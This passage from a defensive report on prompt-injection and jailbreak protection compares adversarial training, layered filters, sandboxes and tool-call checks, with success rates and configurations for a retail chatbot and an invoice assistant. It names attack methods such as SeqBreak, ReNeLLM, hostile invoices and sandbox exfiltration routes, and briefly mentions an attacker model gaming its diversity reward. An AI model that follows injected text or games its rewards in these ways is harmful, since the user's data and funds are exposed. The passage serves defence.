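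The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks not used in training. The most successful attack made the copy trained on the larger collection follow the injection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). The 40 tasks were deliberately difficult, since simple attacks had already succeeded in all of them against the original model. If the two copies were equally resistant, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

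The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both attackers had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of reworded attacks may therefore learn to resist only a handful of techniques.

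This experiment compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than no training. Another result comes closer to showing that extra attacks in the training data can do harm. According to Damianakis and Psounis, when a 2026 study of adversarial training added attacks that clustered on two templates, the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

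Zorz describes a system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made injections succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The share of tasks Qwen3-4B completed when not under attack rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%, so the agent had not become safer by refusing more work.

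OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale. Damianakis and Psounis note that when OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a single defending model, the attacker settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against a varied group of defenders. A company that only tests its agent can more simply ask its testers for results by technique as well as a total.

### When no attack succeeds

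A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, which shows that the tested version has a weakness. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

Some of this uncertainty is simple arithmetic. If each attack has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives

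*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* attacks all fail, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. If 300 hostile invoices all fail, the upper limit is 1%. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack worked against Opus 5, it is 2.3%.

This calculation treats future attacks as a random sample from the same source as the test. Fraudsters don't choose at random, and one who finds a new method may succeed nearly every time. The 300 failures would still be real, but they would not predict how often the new method works. For the same reason, running only the fixed attack against PIGuard, even thousands of times, might not have revealed the 28.0%.

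Tests can more safely compare two versions of a service if both face fresh attacks from equally capable attackers. If the testers develop attacks against the old version and replay them against the new one, the comparison favours the new version. The company can instead search for attacks from scratch on each version, with the same number of attempts. It should also report each version's clean utility, which is how well it performs its tasks when not under attack.

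Rewording an attack achieves little against controls that don't depend on wording, such as CaMeL. Testers should target the assumptions behind the rules, for example by trying to get a fraudulent account number into the supplier file. They should also look for harm the agent can cause without using a tool. In Ma and colleagues' test, seven attacks got past CaMeL with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, all in the travel tasks. This is probably because some of those attacks only ask the agent to recommend a hotel.

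A sandbox is even easier to test because it should contain hostile code whether or not the model would refuse to write it, so testers can leave the model out. They can run hostile code directly in the sandbox and see which files, servers and credentials the code can reach.

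## Combining several controls

Most of these tests cover one control at a time, but companies usually run several together, hoping that one will stop what another misses. Whether this works depends largely on how often the controls miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, the same as with one filter.

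*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a formula for the cases in between. If two filters read the same text and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the misses are independent, 2.8% when the correlation between misses is 0.2, and 5.5% when it is 0.5.

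False positives add up as well. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag 1.99% if their errors are independent, and five such filters will flag 4.9%. If they all flag the same requests, the total stays at 1%. Ideally, the filters would miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless requests, though similar filters are likely to share both kinds of error.

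### Why similar filters fail together

Many detectors are built in similar ways. Nasr and colleagues note that Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all small encoders fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that two detectors from Protect AI and one from the company deepset even start from the same base model. Detectors trained on similar attacks are likely to learn to flag the same suspicious phrases, so an injection that reads like a routine company note may get past all of them. Buyers can rarely check for this overlap, since Liu found that only two of his 15 detectors came with enough information to audit their training data.

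*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested whether safeguards fail together. It applied seven of them to Vicuna-7B, an old open model that is easy to jailbreak, and ran an automated attack that used information about the defences. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guard model alone cut this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57%, while the best of them alone let through 65%. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

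Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the safeguard, and this explained 71% of the correlation between the failures of the six weaker safeguards. Similar design was therefore not the main reason they failed together. The two safeguards trained on the same data had the most closely correlated failures, but only by a small margin, so the experiment offers little direct support for the plausible idea that shared training data makes detectors fail together. Pfister and colleagues had a more encouraging result in the Gandalf game, where only 14.5% of the replayed attacks were blocked by all three of the stronger defences, and each defence caught some that the others missed.

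Layers can also share a weak point unrelated to training. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first tried to spare ordinary users by applying their defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Adding more defences after the classifier would not have stopped these attacks, because prompts passed as safe skipped every later defence.

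### Why a filter and a sandbox fail differently

Filters and sandboxes fail for different reasons. An attacker may get malicious instructions in an invoice past a filter by using wording it doesn't detect, but that wording doesn't open a connection out of the sandbox. Getting out requires a flaw in the sandbox or a route left open, such as the domain lookups in AgentCore.

Multiplying miss rates doesn't work very well for a sandbox, because a sandbox doesn't stop a random share of attacks. If the filter misses 10% of hostile invoices, none of those can send data out through code when the sandbox has no outbound route, but all of them can when it has one that the attacker knows about.

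Limits on tool calls have a similar advantage over filters. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models that tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases. Software that checked each tool call against the user's request let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, but it shows that such a check can work even when the model usually follows the attacker's instructions.

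*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 set-ups on AgentDojo, including pairs of controls. Fixed attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, compared with an average of 7.1% against pairs that only filtered or changed text and 1.7% against pairs that also restricted or checked tool calls.

### CASCADE's recommended combinations

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), the most systematic study of combined jailbreak defences, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages. *Input guards* block suspicious prompts, *input modification* changes the prompt or adds safety instructions, and *output guards* check the answer.

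Luo and Han first ran the attacks against six undefended models. They sorted the attacks into groups and gave every attack in a group the same budget, from 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal. A goal counted as broken if any query succeeded, so unequal budgets would have favoured attacks with more tries. They kept five strong attacks, dropped the defences that most reduced the quality of ordinary answers, and tested the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Finally, they combined the best defences from each stage.

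Input guards worked best. WildGuard, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters, reduced attack success by 79.9% on its own, and three input guards combined reduced it by 94.2%. Input modification reduced it by at most 30.5%. Each additional output guard helped less than the one before. Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67.0%, two output guards by 83.7%, three by 86.7% and four by 87.6%.

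Luo and Han recommend three combinations:

| Priority | Input guards | Input modification | Output guards | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of guards (parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
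| Low memory | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

Gpt-oss-safeguard is an open classifier from OpenAI, and a self-reminder is an added instruction to answer responsibly. Answer quality is based on how often a judge model prefers the defended model's answers to a reference model's. At two bytes per parameter, the guards would need about 86, 70 and 14 gigabytes of memory.

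The results for individual attacks show when a second stage helps. SeqBreak hides a harmful request inside a longer text, such as a list of questions. ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request. The table gives the share of goals for which each attack succeeded against Vicuna with the guards from the "answer quality" combination.

| Attack | No defence | Input guards only | Output guards only | Expected with both, if independent | Measured with both |
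|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqBreak | 100% | 19% | 56% | 11% | 20% |
| ReNeLLM | 91% | 48% | 11% | 6% | 4% |

Against ReNeLLM, the two stages together blocked slightly more attacks than they would have if their effects were independent. Against SeqBreak, the output guards added no protection. Adding a self-reminder then cut SeqBreak's success rate from 20% to 9%. Separate tests of each control would not have predicted this drop, because the self-reminder alone had left the success rate at 96%.

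The combinations also worked on two newer models. The "security" combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It wrongly rejected about 8% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, compared with 1.2% for the low-memory pair. The low-memory pair reduced attack success on Gemini by 84.8% on average, but the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded on 57% of goals.

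CASCADE covers only jailbreaks that a user sends in a single message, and it excludes agents. Single-message tests can be a poor guide to longer conversations. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), they failed to predict the multi-turn results for any of six models. Luo and Han also chose their five attacks for success against undefended models and did not redesign them for each defence. Even for the attack called "Adaptive", they used a ready-made version.

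### Why adaptive attackers do better

Nasr and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They combined several detectors and found that adaptive attacks still got through. They give no success rate for the combinations, so their result can't be compared directly with CASCADE's 97.4%.

The tests differed in several ways. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the detectors' scores and ample computing power, and tested the detectors mainly against injections into agents, where the hostile text can look like ordinary business text. Most of their detectors were small encoders, while CASCADE's combinations include guard models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

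Bayoumi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the attacker by testing one layered defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The defence marks the user's text, adds a safety reminder and has the model review its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of fixed prompts from 34.0% to 9.7%, a 71% reduction. When a language model could write up to ten prompts per goal, the defence cut the rate from 74.3% to 45.0%, a 39% reduction. It also raised false refusals by 10 percentage points on Qwen and 18 on Llama 3.1.

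Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts. In a sample of 100 goals, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 with the defence in place. But CASCADE allowed up to 80 queries, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. CASCADE's attacks mostly reused prepared methods, while Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker wrote its own prompts. CASCADE's separate guard models are probably also better at spotting harmful answers than a small model reviewing its own.

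A guard can do well against one kind of attacker and much worse against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model let through 3% of attacks from the automated search but 19% when a language model rewrote the requests, even though the rewriting attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for agents. Against three combinations of controls, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, while attacks written for the combination succeeded 8 to 11% of the time.

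Much of the disagreement is therefore about which attacker to expect. CASCADE's figures are a reasonable guide to how well its combinations stop people who copy known jailbreaks, but a much weaker guide to how well those combinations stop someone who studies the defence. Luo and Han's combinations have not yet been tested against that second kind of attacker.

### When layers interfere with each other

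Extra layers can also stop a service from working. Chen and colleagues tested a four-part defence of spotlighting, PromptArmor, a check on tool calls and a second filter that deletes commands. No fixed attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.0% without a defence. A simpler pair of controls, which marked untrusted text with delimiters and restricted the available tools, let through 0.4% of fixed attacks and completed 77.5% of tasks. Attacks written specifically for each defence succeeded 8.0% of the time in both cases.

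Interactions between controls caused 30 of the four-part defence's 38 failures on ordinary tasks. For example, spotlighting added a marker to a file's ID number, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist. In other cases, a filter removed information that the tool-call check needed to approve a legitimate action. Preserving more information about where the text came from raised the share of tasks completed to 35.0%, still with no successful attacks.

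False refusals can grow in the same way. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone, but the assembled system refused 83%. A company therefore has to test the complete system on ordinary work, because adding up the separate false refusal rates can underestimate the total.

### A configuration for the customer chatbot

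Visitors who try to get forbidden text from the retailer's chatbot can keep trying, so the chatbot needs controls on what it says and on how often someone can attack it.

| Layer | Reason |
|---|---|
| No tools, and no secrets in the system message | A successful attack can't take an action or reveal a password |
| Instructions that limit the chatbot to the retailer's business | In the Gandalf game, players generally beat fewer levels when the chatbot had a narrower job |
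| Daily message cap and a maximum answer length | These limit attempts and costs even when no classifier notices an attack |
| Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input | Prompt Guard looks for wording meant to take control of the model, and gpt-oss-safeguard looks for harmful requests |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | They catch many reworded requests that the input guards miss |
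| Links only to the retailer's own site | A fixed rule stops other links however the visitor words the request |
| Session block after five flags | It stops visitors who keep sending attacks that the guards recognise |
| Logs of flagged conversations | Staff can find new attacks and false alarms |

The session block depends on the guards, so an attack that none of them flags also avoids the block. The daily cap applies whether or not a guard flags anything. The retailer should also give at least one guard the whole conversation, so that it has some chance of catching requests spread over several messages.

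These guards make up CASCADE's "answer quality" combination, which wrongly rejected 7 to 8% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Questions about parcels and refunds should cause fewer false alarms. If each of the four guards wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, independently, customers would get about four mistaken refusals per 1,000 messages. Only about two in a million customers who sent 50 messages would reach five flags. Real false alarms cluster, so the retailer should measure both rates on its own conversations.

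A small retailer may not have enough memory to run all four guards. It could start with the low-memory pair, but it should add an output guard, because the ReNeLLM attack succeeded for 43% of goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5 when that pair was the only defence.

### A configuration for the invoice assistant

For the invoice assistant, the user is honest and the attacker may need only one email, so the main protection should be limits on what the assistant can do after reading that email.

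| Layer | Reason | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software matches the invoice to an order and starts a task for that supplier | The invoice can't choose the task | A fake invoice can copy a real order number |
| Unicode cleaning and removal of hidden text | The clerk and the model receive the same text | Visible commands remain |
| A model without tools extracts fixed fields | Commands don't reach the model that controls the tools | The extracted values may be false |
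| Rules take email addresses and account numbers only from company records | They hold even if a model obeys the invoice | The records may contain a fraudster's details |
| A sandbox without network access or credentials does the sums | Hostile code can't reach files or servers | The code can return a false total |
| The clerk approves changed bank details and mismatched totals | Software can't tell a genuine change from a fraudulent one | The clerk may approve without checking |
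| Logs of documents and tool calls | Staff can trace an attack and remove the hostile email | The harm may already be done |

The rules have to check the details of each call as well as the name of the tool. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 working attack variants through four versions of the rules. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the details let through 18, stricter checks let through 6, and rules tied to the user's specific task let through 1.

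Clerks should approve only exceptions, and the software should cap the number of approval requests per invoice. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, human approval without fixed rules failed because the attacker could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Reviewing only the most dangerous actions added nothing to the strictest rules, which had already blocked all of them. Reviewing ordinary-looking actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the remaining harm by 62%. These results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes.

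This configuration leaves out two common controls. A strict rate limit on the clerk would mostly restrict someone who isn't the attacker, although the company should still cap the cost of each task. A screening classifier can run in the background and log suspicious invoices, but there is less reason to let it block them. In the same simulation, adding spotlighting and a detector to the strictest rules cut the success rate of a single disguised attack from 4% to 0.3%. These additions didn't help against a fully compromised model, and they reduced completed tasks from 98% to 93%.

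An invoice might merely state where the supplier's auditor receives payment records. Cleaning does not remove this text because it is visible, and a classifier may well label it harmless. But the extraction form has no field for an auditor's address, so the model that controls the tools never receives it. If a mistake in the form let the address through, the rules would still block any email to it.

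These checks will sometimes stop legitimate invoices too. If three of the layers each independently stopped 1% of them, about 3% would go to the clerk, or about six a day for a company that receives 200 legitimate invoices daily.
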